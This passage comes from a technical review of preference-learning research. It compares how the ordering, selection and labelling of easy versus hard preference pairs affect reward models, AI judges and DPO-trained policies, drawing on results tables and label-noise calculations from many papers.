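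Lin and colleagues tested the LLaMA and Gemma reward models against human preference labels. The table gives the share of pairs each model ranked correctly. All the methods used the same number of training pairs.

| Training pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, contrastive only | 65% | 77% | 78% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, random only (conventional training) | 71% | 76% | 82% |
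| LLaMA-3-8B, four-stage curriculum | 77% | 81% | 89% |
| Gemma-1-2B, contrastive only | 61% | 67% | 72% |
| Gemma-1-2B, random only (conventional training) | 59% | 69% | 71% |
| Gemma-1-2B, four-stage curriculum | 68% | 72% | 79% |

The curriculum beat conventional training by 3 to 9 percentage points. On summaries, the gain was largest for pairs the human annotators were unsure about. But the curriculum's reward models also trained on different pairs than the conventional models did. A reward model trained on all four kinds of pair in random order might have gained just as much, and there are no accuracy figures for any order except the curriculum's.

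### Changing the order of the stages

Lin and colleagues compared orderings of the training pairs only by their effect on a policy. They used each reward model to train a policy by reinforcement learning, then gave 1,000 prompts to the policy and the model it started from and had GPT-4o compare their responses. The figures below are the policy's win rates on harmlessness, helpfulness and summaries.

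| Training of the reward model | Gemma-1-2B | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, easy to hard | 92 / 93 / 88 | 93 / 95 / 92 | 96 / 97 / 95 |
| Four stages, shuffled | 85 / 85 / 82 | 86 / 87 / 85 | 90 / 91 / 88 |
| Four stages, hard to easy | 82 / 81 / 75 | 80 / 82 / 81 | 89 / 91 / 87 |
| Contrastive pairs gradually giving way to random ones | 86 / 89 / 83 | 86 / 91 / 88 | 90 / 92 / 89 |
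| Random pairs only | 83 / 86 / 80 | 88 / 90 / 85 | 91 / 93 / 90 |
| Contrastive pairs only | 83 / 87 / 77 | 85 / 88 / 81 | 89 / 92 / 87 |

Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, the easy-to-hard order beat the shuffled stages by 7 points and the reversed order by 10. These gaps are too large to come from the choice of prompts, since a win rate of 90% on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1 point. Results also vary between training runs, with a standard deviation of 1 to 4 points over five runs in the main experiments, but Lin and colleagues don't report this figure for the reversed and shuffled orders.

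The shuffled control is weaker than its name suggests because it shuffles only the order of the four stages, so each kind of pair still appears in one block. Ordinary training would shuffle the individual pairs, but no run did this with the mixed pool. The result could also depend on which stage came last. Only six of the 24 possible orders end on random pairs, and the paper does not report which order the shuffle produced.

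The win rates also depend on GPT-4o's stylistic biases. If GPT-4o favors the style that prompting for good answers produces, a reward model that learned this style would yield a higher win rate without being a better judge of quality. Checking the bridging labels with GPT-4o does not guard against this, because the check would have the same bias. Still, across the four training methods with both measures, win rates mostly rise with the reward model's accuracy on human labels, so they are probably a reasonable stand-in for that accuracy.

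#### What the reward model saw last

Reversing the order changes the last stage of training as well as the first. The reversed order ends with contrastive pairs, in which one response is deliberately bad. The policy starts reinforcement learning by writing ordinary responses, so the reward model has to tell ordinary responses apart just after training on pairs that never required it.

The results fit this explanation. A reward model trained in reverse order did about as well as one trained on contrastive pairs alone, so the three earlier stages seem to have had no benefit that lasted through the final one. For Qwen, the two models scored within 1 point of each other on every task. For the smaller models, the reversed order scored up to 6 points lower.

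Finishing on random pairs can't fully explain the forward order's success, though. Two other schedules also finish on them, but had lower average win rates than the forward order's 93.4%. Training on random pairs alone averaged 87.3%, and the gradual mixture, which moves in six steps from all contrastive to all random pairs, averaged 88.2%. Lin and colleagues attribute the mixture's shortfall to the missing bridging pairs. But half of the mixture's pairs are random, compared with a quarter in the four-stage version, so it also has more of the pairs whose AI labels are least reliable.

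Another variant suggests that random pairs may be unnecessary. The model writes an ordinary response, then an improved and a worsened version of it. The reward model trains on improved against worsened, then ordinary against worsened, then improved against ordinary. None of these pairs needs a labeller. The average win rate was 90.2%, 2.9 points higher than with conventional training.

An experiment with two reward models would separate the two explanations. One model would be trained on the four stages in the forward order and the other on the first three stages in reverse, with random pairs last for both. If the two models performed equally well, the forward order's advantage would come from ending with random pairs.

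### Sorting by the reward model's own margin

Lin and colleagues also tested an adaptive curriculum, which provides better evidence about order than the shuffled stages do. Before each stage, the reward model scores both responses in every pair it hasn't yet trained on. It then trains on the pairs with the largest gaps between the two scores, taking a quarter of the full set each time. The gap doesn't depend on the label, so a pair counts as easy even if the model confidently ranks it wrong. A static version sorts the pairs once, using scores from a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model.

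They ran both versions on random pairs alone and on the mixed pool from the four-stage curriculum. The table shows win rates averaged over the nine combinations of model and task.

| How the pairs were sorted | Random pairs only | Mixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 87.3% | No run |
| By a separate reward model, once | 88.4% | 91.0% |
| By the reward model's own scores, before each stage | 90.2% | 92.8% |
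| By how the pairs were made (the four stages) | Does not apply | 93.4% |

The first column compares different orders for the same number of random pairs. Sorting by the reward model's own scores raised the win rate in all nine combinations, by 1 to 7 points and 2.9 on average. Six of the gains are only 1 or 2 points, which is within the usual variation between runs, but it would be unusual to see gains in all nine by chance. This is fairly good evidence that an easy-first order can help a reward model, though GPT-4o's verdicts on a policy are again the only measure.

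Sorting by the separate reward model helped much less. The average gain was 1.1 points, and the win rate fell in four of the nine combinations. One reason may be that another model's margin is a poor measure of what is easy for the model in training. Another may be that the order never changed. The comparison can't separate the two, because the adaptive version used both a different scorer and repeated scoring.

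Switching from random pairs to the mixed pool added another 2.6 points under each kind of sorting. The data and the order therefore contributed about equally to the adaptive version's 5.5-point gain over conventional training.

On the mixed pool, the static four-stage curriculum did better than the adaptive one in six combinations, worse in two and the same in one, and no difference exceeded 3 points. Adapting the order brought no further benefit when the way of making the pairs had already produced a range of difficulty. The two methods may have ordered the pairs similarly, since the typical gap between scores shrank from stage to stage in both, although the static stages overlapped more. Lin and colleagues suggest that some spread of difficulty within each stage may help the model generalise.

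#### The cost of re-sorting

The adaptive version costs more because of the repeated scoring. With four stages, the reward model has to score all the pairs before the first stage, three quarters of them before the second and half before the third. The last quarter needs no scoring, because every remaining pair goes into the last stage. The total is

1 + 3/4 + 1/2 = 9/4

of a full pass over the data, which is the figure in the paper. The first pass takes place before the reward model has trained on any of the pairs, when its scores are mostly noise. Starting with a random quarter instead would reduce the total to 5/4.

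For k equal stages, the same sum gives

(k + 1)/2 − 1/k

passes. Lin and colleagues describe the cost of finer stages as growing exponentially, but by this formula it grows roughly in proportion to their number. Eight stages would need about 4.4 passes.

Re-sorting takes a modest amount of compute compared with labelling. Compute can be estimated roughly by multiplying the number of passes by the model's size in billions of parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter reward model, re-sorting comes to 9/4 × 8 = 18. Labelling a quarter of the pairs with the 70-billion-parameter labeller comes to 17.5, and labelling all of them, as conventional training does, comes to 70. The adaptive curriculum on the mixed pool would therefore come to 35.5, about half the compute of conventional labelling, and probably less, since the labeller also has to write out its reasons. The static curriculum takes even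 less compute, but it requires pairs made to order, and a developer with an existing dataset of ordinary pairs can only sort them.

### Judges trained in stages

In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) also trained a judge on easy pairs first. The judge compares two AI-generated video clips with sound, both made from the same prompt. It scores each clip on five criteria, such as audio quality and how well the sound matches the picture, and then names the better one.

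The first stage used 4,390 easy pairs, each with clips from two different generators, one usually much better than the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the example judgments, and in a trial on 200 such pairs it agreed with people 80% of the time. It agreed with people only 60% of the time on the hard pairs, which had two clips from the same generator, so people labelled all 9,146 of them. The second stage used only the 4,436 hard pairs for which Gemini had produced a judgment that chose the same clip as people did and scored it higher on the criteria they had cited. The third stage used reinforcement learning on nearly all the hard pairs.

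The second-stage filter probably removed many of the hardest pairs, because it kept only those Gemini got right. If so, the judge trained on easy pairs first, then moderately hard ones, and finally the full range of difficulty.

Training raised the judge's agreement with people from 63.3% to 76.3% on easy test pairs, from 54.8% to 66.0% on hard ones, and from 55.0% to 63.4% on pairs from generators it had not seen in training. These gains are substantial, but they can't be attributed to the order of the pairs, because the source of the labels changed between the first two stages and the training method changed before the third. Huang, Tu and colleagues also did not train a judge with a stage left out or with the easy and hard pairs mixed together.

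They do give a plausible reason for starting with easy pairs. The judge must first learn to fill in the scoring form, and until it can produce a valid verdict, it learns little from a subtle comparison. This applies to judges that write structured answers but not to reward models, which output a number from the start. It also supports only a short first stage. The first stage took 400 of the 2,000 training updates. Huang, Tu and colleagues warn that a judge trained only on easy pairs might learn to recognise particular generators, and a longer first stage would increase that risk.

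*FairJudge* offers even less evidence about difficulty, because its three stages train different skills and use different methods: imitation of written judgments, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Leaving out any one stage lowered the judge's agreement with the reference labels by 1.1 to 3.4 points across three test sets. On the set with human labels, the full judge scored 76.8%, versus 74.1% without the first stage, 75.7% without the second and 74.5% without the third. Each stage therefore seems to help, but the experiment did not test the stages in a different order.

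### Ordering pairs for DPO

More experiments on order use policies trained with DPO. The most detailed are by Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*. They took 5,000 prompts, each with four responses rated by GPT-4, and paired the best response with each of the others. They treated the pair of best and worst as the easiest and the pair of best and second-best as the hardest.

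Curri-DPO trains on all the easy pairs, then all the middle ones, then all the hard ones. Before each new stage, it also replaces DPO's reference model with the policy from the previous stage. The results below are for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10. The other columns are win rates against the model before DPO, also judged by GPT-4.

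| Order of the three sets of pairs | Reference model | MT-Bench | Vicuna | WizardLM | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled together | Fixed | 6.91 | 84.3% | 74.7% | 79.3% |
| Easy to hard, one continuous run | Fixed | 7.04 | 74.6% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Easy to hard, three separate stages | Fixed | 6.94 | 85.0% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Easy to hard, three separate stages | Updated | 7.43 | 90.7% | 87.1% | 87.9% |

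The shuffled run is the control that the mixed pool in *Curriculum-RLAIF* lacks. Compared with shuffling, the easy-to-hard order alone had mixed effects. When training was one continuous run, it did slightly better on MT-Bench and worse on the other three tests. When training was split into separate stages with a fixed reference, it barely changed the MT-Bench and Vicuna results but gained 7 points on WizardLM and 4 on UltraFeedback.

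Updating the reference raised all four results, three of them by more than ordering the pairs did. This may be because DPO measures its implicit rewards relative to the reference, so replacing the reference with the current policy resets every implicit margin to zero. Each pair then begins the new stage with a gradient weight of 0.5, and the policy can move further from where it started. A reward model has no reference to update, so it cannot get this part of the gain.

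Pattnaik and colleagues did not test updating the reference model between stages of shuffled pairs, so it is unclear whether the update would help without the curriculum. Their second experiment, with a Mistral model and human ratings, gave similar results. The MT-Bench score was 5.44 with shuffled pairs, 5.36 with ordered pairs and a fixed reference, and 5.71 with ordered pairs and an updated reference.

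Updating the reference model did not help consistently either. With the Zephyr pairs ranked by the model's own probabilities instead of GPT-4's ratings, updating lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.36 to 7.01 but raised the three win rates. Differences of a few tenths on MT-Bench evidently depend on details other than the order of the pairs.

They also reversed the order for a 13-billion-parameter model. It scored 0.07 lower on MT-Bench than the model trained from easy to hard, and between 3 and 6 points lower on the three win rates. Its scores were very close to those of a model trained on the easy pairs alone, with 6.98 against 7.00 on MT-Bench and 75.6% for both on Vicuna. Lin and colleagues' reversed reward models showed the same pattern. In both cases, the models seem to have retained little from the hard pairs after training on the easy ones.

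The forward order does not seem to have the opposite problem. Training Zephyr on the hard pairs alone gave the lowest MT-Bench score of the three sets, 6.84, but the curriculum that ended with them scored higher, even with a fixed reference. Perhaps a model keeps what it learned from easy pairs because hard pairs don't contradict it, while a long run of easy pairs rewards coarse differences and makes the model forget finer ones. Neither paper tests this explanation.

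#### Image models

*Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues, 2024) applied an easy-first order to models that generate images. A reward model ranks several images for each prompt, and two images far apart in the ranking form an easy pair. Later stages add harder pairs and keep the easier ones. The method did better than DPO with randomly drawn pairs on nine benchmarks, and matched its results with a tenth as many images.

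The curriculum changes the mix of pairs as well as their order. Suppose a prompt has 13 ranked images, which make 78 pairs, and the curriculum has three stages. The first stage uses the 10 pairs that are 9 to 12 places apart. The second adds the 26 pairs that are 5 to 8 places apart, and the third adds the remaining 42. Random drawing would use the 10 easiest pairs 13% of the time. In the curriculum, they make up all of the first stage, 28% of the second and 13% of the third, or 47% overall if the stages are equally long. Any gain could therefore come from training more on clear comparisons, whenever they appear. A control that drew the easy pairs 47% of the time throughout would show whether the order matters.

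#### Two kinds of difficulty

Li, Geng and colleagues' grid sorts pairs by both prompt complexity and how close the responses are. After ordinary DPO, their policy's win rate was 22.2% lower on complex prompts with close responses than on simple prompts with clearly different responses. They report that the adaptive route through the grid gave better overall results than the fixed routes. Their fixed routes also update the reference model whenever the policy has moved far enough from it, so, as with Curri-DPO, a gain over ordinary DPO could come from these updates rather than the order of the pairs.

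The theory behind the method is that easy pairs give steadier updates. Li, Geng and colleagues attribute one part of the variance in DPO's updates to complex prompts and the other to close responses. A curriculum that starts with simple prompts and clear preferences would therefore have little noise at first. Their measurements support the role of complex prompts, since the variance was about three times as high for the most complex third of prompts as for the simplest third.

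The second part is less convincing. In their results, the variance was 1.7 to 2.0 times as high for the pairs with the clearest preferences as for the closest pairs, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The labels in the table may refer to difficulty, in which case they are the wrong way round. If the labels are correct, the measurements fit Xie and colleagues' finding that responses with very different representations produce larger updates, and starting with easy pairs would make early training noisy.

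### When order made no difference

The clearest evidence against easy-first training comes from models trained to solve problems. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) generated arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty they could control exactly. They set difficulty by the number of steps in the solution in one set, and in another by the number of characters in a puzzle where each character either always lies or always tells the truth.

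They trained six models, with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, on the easier levels and tested them on harder ones. For the arithmetic problems with step-by-step solutions, the training problems had 1 to 5 steps and the test problems had up to 18. They compared random, easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, with the same number of training updates for each. They did this both for models trained to imitate written solutions and for models trained with reinforcement learning. No order gave a consistent advantage. The table shows accuracy on arithmetic problems with 11 or more steps, after training with the GRPO algorithm.

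| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |

Training made a large difference to some of these models, but the order of the training data made almost none. Mordig and colleagues also cite *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu et al., 2021) as evidence that no particular curriculum reliably beats random order.

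This experiment is better controlled than any of those on preference pairs, but its conditions differed in ways that may matter. The solvers trained on problems with known answers, so the hard problems had no more label noise than the easy ones, whereas hard preference pairs usually do. Lin and colleagues found that their 70-billion-parameter labeller agreed with people less often on pairs people were less sure about. A reward model that has already learned the main differences from clean pairs may be harder to mislead with noisy ones, in which case an easy-first order would help reward models without helping solvers. Mordig and colleagues also fixed the amount of training and looked mainly at the final result, and they note that a curriculum might still speed up learning.

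Training from hard to easy did no consistent harm to the solvers, but it left Lin and colleagues' policies 10 points worse on average. In the arithmetic and logic problems, easy examples follow the same rules as hard ones and differ only in length or size. The easy pairs in *Curriculum-RLAIF* are a different kind of example, with a deliberately bad response and a label that comes from the prompt. That difference would explain why finishing on easy examples hurt only the policies. If that explanation is right, it matters less whether the pairs go strictly from easy to hard than whether the last ones resemble the responses the evaluator will have to judge.

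## When do hard pairs teach, and when do they mostly add errors?

Good models often write responses of similar quality, so if the last pairs in training should resemble the responses an evaluator will judge, many of those pairs will be hard. Hard pairs can correct an evaluator's mistakes. But a pair can also look hard because its label is wrong, and a wrong label becomes a more likely explanation as the evaluator improves.

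### Why selecting mistakes gets riskier

Suppose a curriculum selects the pairs on which the evaluator disagrees with the label. Let η be the share of labels that are wrong and a the evaluator's accuracy, measured against the truth. A disagreement can arise in two ways. The label is right and the evaluator wrong with probability (1 − η)(1 − a), and the label is wrong and the evaluator right with probability ηa. If both are wrong they agree, since a pair has only two possible orders. The mislabelled share of the disagreements is therefore

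ηa / (ηa + (1 − η)(1 − a)).

As an evaluator becomes more accurate, labelling errors make up a larger share of its disagreements with the labels, because it makes fewer mistakes while the number of wrong labels stays the same. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with 5% of the labels wrong, an evaluator with 70% accuracy would disagree with 3,200 labels, of which 350 (11%) are wrong. At 95% accuracy, it would disagree with 950, half of them wrong. At 99%, it would disagree with 590, of which 495 (84%) are wrong, and the evaluator is mistaken about only the other 95.

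When the evaluator is as accurate as the labels, half of their disagreements are due to wrong labels. Once the evaluator is more accurate, a disagreement is more likely to be a label error than an evaluator error. A developer may not notice this, because the evaluator with 99% accuracy agrees with only 94% of the labels and so seems to have far more left to learn than it does.

The calculation assumes that every pair has one right answer, that the evaluator has not memorised the labels, and that its errors are independent of the labelling errors. The last assumption is doubtful. An evaluator that has learned its labellers' preference for long answers will make some of the same mistakes, and searching for disagreements will not find those pairs. If all the mistakes of the evaluator with 99% accuracy were on mislabelled pairs, every disagreement with the labels would be a labelling error.

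Hard pairs probably also have more wrong labels than easy ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes noise in preference data as varying by example, with complex or ambiguous prompts causing more disagreement. The formula then applies to each difficulty level separately, using the evaluator's and labels' accuracy at that level. The table shows the mislabelled share of the disagreements for two rates of wrong labels.

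| Evaluator's accuracy on the level | 5% of labels wrong | 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11% | 37% |
| 80% | 17% | 50% |
| 90% | 32% | 69% |
| 95% | 50% | 83% |
| 99% | 84% | 96% |

If 20% of the labels are wrong and the model judges 80% of pairs correctly, selecting the pairs where the model disagrees with the label already yields as many labelling errors as real model mistakes. An adaptive curriculum that moves towards hard pairs could reach this point quite early.

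#### Why random errors do less harm

Experiments with random errors are more reassuring. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the better and worse responses in some training pairs and found reward models fairly robust to these swaps. As the noise increased, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5.

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the best margin for a group of similar pairs favors the response that most of the labels prefer. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the best margin is about 1.4, and the ranking is still right. If a selection rule raises the share of wrong labels to 60%, the best margin falls to about −0.4, and the model learns the wrong order. Selecting disagreements can therefore do harm even when the full dataset has few enough errors for ordinary training to tolerate.

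Other experiments found less robustness to label errors. In *PaTaRM* (2025), the peak performance of a plain Bradley-Terry reward model declined steadily as the share of flipped labels rose, whereas an evaluator that reasons in writing tolerated 10–20% flipped labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with half of its labels replaced by random ones. The model still scored 75.7% on RewardBench, but its scores fell more in the Chat-Hard and reasoning categories than in the others, which suggests that fine distinctions need cleaner labels than coarse ones.

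Tests with random flips also leave out the most worrying case, where errors are concentrated in the hard pairs. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, tests its label-correction method for DPO training by flipping every pair with the same probability, from 0 to 30%. A method could do well under such noise and still fail when the hard pairs contain most of the errors.

Researchers use low reward-model margins to find both mislabelled pairs and correctly labelled but difficult ones, so the two are hard to tell apart. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, includes a method that trains eight reward models on a dataset, averages their margins and treats the pairs with the lowest averages as mislabelled. A curriculum that looks for hard pairs would choose many of the same pairs for extra training. To find out which kind is more common, a developer could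 have experts relabel 100 of the pairs where the reward models disagree with the label, which would estimate the mislabelled share to within about 10 percentage points.

### Discarding the hardest pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue for leaving out the hardest pairs, even when their labels are right. They used DPO to train policies, not evaluators. To measure difficulty, they split a dataset in half, trained a model on each half and recorded its loss on the pairs in the other half. They did this three times and averaged each pair's losses. Models learned the pairs in a similar order from run to run, so the ranking was not just noise.

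They then compared training on all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easy to hard, and only the easiest 50–60% in random order. Training on the hardest pairs lowered performance across four language models and two datasets. Training on the easy pairs worked about as well in random order as in sorted order, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a large dataset of answers rated by an AI model. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, was 27.1% for a Mistral model, compared with 15.1% under ordinary DPO. For a Llama model, it was 24.9%, compared with 18.2%.

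Gao and colleagues argue that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen models of three sizes on growing shares of a smaller dataset, starting with the easiest pairs. The best share was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Both figures are approximate because they are the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs, but the larger model's higher share fits the explanation. A 7-billion-parameter model also did slightly worse with a difficulty ranking from a 3-billion-parameter model than with its own.

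#### Could the labels be to blame?

To test whether wrong labels were responsible, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. This did not help, and they conclude that label noise is not the main cause. But flipping every label in a group reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half the labels were wrong to begin with. If 30% were wrong before the flip, 70% would be wrong after it. The test therefore rules out mislabelling in most of the hardest 40% of pairs, but a substantial minority could still have been mislabelled.

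Wang, Zheng and colleagues got the opposite result with reward models. When they flipped the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength, a reward model trained on those pairs learned preferences much better. The two findings are compatible if most of the wrong labels are in the hardest fifth of the data, although the datasets also differed.

A more selective test supports Gao and colleagues. They used a separate reward model to identify probable labelling errors in UltraFeedback and flipped only those labels. The length-controlled win rate rose by less than 1 percentage point for both models, far less than with Selective DPO. However, the reward model may miss errors on the hardest pairs.

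#### The problem of length

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer responses, and a later comparison suggests this could account for much of the gain. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a Llama model with a newer judge. The ordinary win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%.

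Length matters even more for an evaluator. If the better response is usually the longer one, pairs in which the shorter response is better will tend to look hard. Discarding them would remove the examples that could stop a reward model from relying on length. Gao and colleagues report that the implicit reward of their policies became more accurate on test pairs, but they say they validated the principle only for DPO.

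#### Hard prompts

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, found a similar pattern for hard prompts. In their version of self-play, a policy writes five responses to each prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and the policy trains on that pair with DPO. They measured a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of ten responses, where a lower average means a harder prompt. Rewards for different prompts are not strictly comparable, but GPT-4o's difficulty ratings fell into the same quarter of the scale as their reward-based measure more than 85% of the time.

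A Llama-based model called Tulu had a length-controlled win rate of 24.2% when trained on the hardest quarter of the prompts, compared with 29.5% when trained on equally large samples of easier prompts. The table shows how changing the selection or the order of the full set affected the results.

| Prompts used to train Tulu | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All, in random order | 34.4% | 36.5% |
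| All, from easy to hard | 33.8% | 34.8% |
| Random 30% | 33.5% | 35.5% |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9% | 45.8% |

Pruning helped, but ordering did not. Xiao, Kim and colleagues also tried to improve the preferred responses to hard prompts, by choosing the best of 20 or by taking them from a 70-billion-parameter model. None of the four reported variants raised the length-controlled win rate by as much as 0.1 points. They conclude that the policy's capacity is the limit. But the same kind of reward model chose the responses throughout. If it ranks answers to hard prompts badly, sampling more answers gives it more chances to pick a wrong one.

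For a more capable policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the disadvantage nearly vanished, with 34.3% for hard prompts and 34.8% for easier ones. This model has about as many parameters as Tulu, so the disadvantage may depend on what a model can already do rather than on its size.

### Training on hard pairs with a different loss

Pang and colleagues agree that hard pairs can damage DPO training, but they attribute the damage to DPO's loss function. Their method, MixDPO, treats a pair as hard when an AI model's ratings of the two responses differ by less than 0.5. In UltraFeedback, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs meet this definition. The policy first trains with DPO on the other pairs, from the largest rating gap to the smallest. It then learns to imitate only the better response in each hard pair.

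The switch is meant to avoid a side effect of DPO called likelihood displacement. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall even while both responses become less likely. If the log probability of the better response drops by 5 and that of the worse one by 10, the implicit margin grows by 5β. This lowers the loss, but the policy is now about 150 times less likely to write the better response. Pang and colleagues suggest that this is more likely to happen when the responses are nearly identical. Imitation avoids the problem because it can only raise the better response's probability.

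The results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters were mixed.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, ordinary | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |

MixDPO did best on three of the four measures but scored below ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Pang and colleagues describe its gains as consistent, which this result contradicts. With a Mistral model, MixDPO roughly matched DPO on Arena-Hard and beat it on the other three measures.

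Pang and colleagues also ran MixDPO without the final imitation stage, dropping the hard pairs altogether. Including the stage noticeably improved the length-controlled win rate but barely changed the ordinary one. The hard pairs were therefore useful, but only in small amounts. When they raised the threshold to 1.5, so that about half the dataset counted as hard, the ordinary win rate fell to 2.6%, well below the model's 10.2% before any preference training.

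Likelihood displacement cannot occur in a reward model, because only the difference between its two scores matters, and lowering both makes no text less likely. This removes one reason to exclude hard pairs from the ordinary loss when training a reward model. MixDPO also has no direct counterpart for reward models, because they do not write responses and so cannot imitate the better one. A judge could imitate a written explanation of the right verdict on a hard pair, but Pang and colleagues did not train judges.

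### Concentrating on hard pairs

Other researchers give hard pairs more influence. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) trains a policy on pairs with a small implicit reward margin, because those pairs produce larger updates. The argument assumes a non-negative margin, meaning that the model already ranks the pair as the label does. It leaves out the hardest pairs, where either the model or the label is wrong.

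Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, also train a policy. HPS stands for Hard Preference Sampling. For each prompt there is one preferred response and many rejected ones, including 100 generated by a language model. A reward model scores them, and training draws one rejected response at a time with a probability proportional to

e^(γ × score).

When γ is positive, the method favours rejected responses with high scores, those closest to the preferred response. In the experiments, γ rose in steps from −5 to 5 during training. Suppose three rejected responses have scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. At first the method draws the worst one 92% of the time and the best one less than 1% of the time. By the end these figures have swapped. This makes the method an easy-to-hard curriculum on a fixed schedule, so comparing it with ordinary DPO does not separate the benefit of using hard responses from the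 benefit of moving from easy to hard.

On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, Hard Preference Sampling raised the average implicit margin from DPO's 0.35 to 2.72. The loss trains this margin directly, so a larger margin does not prove that the responses are better. A separate reward model gave the two policies almost the same score, 0.430 and 0.431. In a study with 20 raters and 30 questions, the average quality rating rose from 3.82 to 3.93 out of 5. The difference was clearer with an AI judge, which preferred the Hard Preference Sampling policy in 59% of comparisons and the DPO policy in 14%.

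Emphasizing close responses also has a drawback that the theory behind the method does not cover. A rejected response that scores almost as high as the preferred one may be just as good, so the method puts the most weight on the labels most likely to be arbitrary.

#### An evaluator trained on its own mistakes

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, trained an evaluator on hard pairs. It is a judge with 4 billion parameters that writes criteria for a good answer after reading only the prompt, then applies the same criteria to each response and gives it a score. They selected its training pairs in three steps:

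1. The untrained model scored both responses in about 80,000 pairs several times. Hu, He and colleagues kept the 29,000 pairs on which it scored the better response higher in at most 60% of attempts.
2. They sampled about 12,000 of these to balance the types of task.
3. A much stronger model, Qwen3-Max, wrote three sets of criteria for each pair and scored each response three times under every set. About 5,700 pairs remained, on which at least one set of criteria led to the labelled order in all nine comparisons.

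The third step removed more than half of the pairs, but it may have made the remaining labels more accurate. Suppose 20% of the hard pairs have wrong labels, and the stronger model judges 80% of the hard pairs correctly, with errors independent of the label errors. The model then agrees with the label on 68% of the pairs, including 4% where both are wrong. Keeping only the pairs where they agree lowers the label error rate from 20% to about 6%. It also discards the 16% of pairs where the label is right and the model is wrong, which could be the most useful pairs for training.

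The trained judge averaged 81.1% on three benchmarks, compared with 72.8% for the model it started from. It trained on 5,700 pairs and did better than several larger evaluators trained on tens or hundreds of thousands. But Hu, He and colleagues did not compare the hard pairs with the same number of easier or random ones. Their ablations, which remove one component at a time, cover the shared criteria, the training method and the quality filters, but not the 60% limit. They also measured difficulty only once, before training, so the selection is static.

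*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies a similar rule to a reward model. It adds constructed pairs with known labels to an ordinary preference dataset, but only those that are hard for an existing reward model. A pair with a clear winner counts as hard if that model gives the right order a probability below 0.8. Training also includes the original pairs, which should make the reward model less likely to forget them.

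### Can the results be reconciled?

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because these methods train different things, define "hard" differently and get their labels from different sources.

| Method | What it trains | What makes an example hard | Treatment of hard examples | Labels for hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Policy | High loss under other DPO models | Discarded | AI ratings |
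| Xiao, Kim and colleagues | Policy | Low average reward for the prompt | Discarded | Reward model |
| Pang and colleagues | Policy | Small rating gap | Imitation of the better response | AI ratings |
| Zou and colleagues | Policy | Rejected response with a high score | Drawn more often as training goes on | Reward model |
| Hu, He and colleagues | Judge | Right in at most 60% of attempts | Only these kept | Original labels confirmed by a stronger model |

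Label quality could explain much of the difference. The methods that discarded hard examples mostly kept the original labels, and Gao and colleagues saw a larger drop on UltraFeedback, known to contain mislabelled pairs, than on a smaller, cleaner dataset. The evaluators that benefited from hard pairs had better labels for them. Hu, He and colleagues had a stronger model confirm each label, and in *Causal Rubrics* the labels followed from how the pairs were constructed. Liu, Zeng and colleagues relabelled the pairs they had chosen to target their reward model's mistakes. Singh and colleagues, whose judges improved when trained on responses from stronger models, used problems with known answers.

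The calculation at the start of the section predicts this, but no experiment has tested it directly. A direct test would be to train the same evaluator on the same hard pairs, once with their original labels and once with corrected ones.

The evidence that capability matters is more direct. Gao and colleagues and Xiao, Kim and colleagues both varied the model and found that stronger models handled hard examples better. As an evaluator improves during an adaptive curriculum, it can learn more from correctly labelled hard pairs, but the pairs it still gets wrong are more likely to be mislabelled. Hard pairs therefore remain useful only if the labels also become more accurate.

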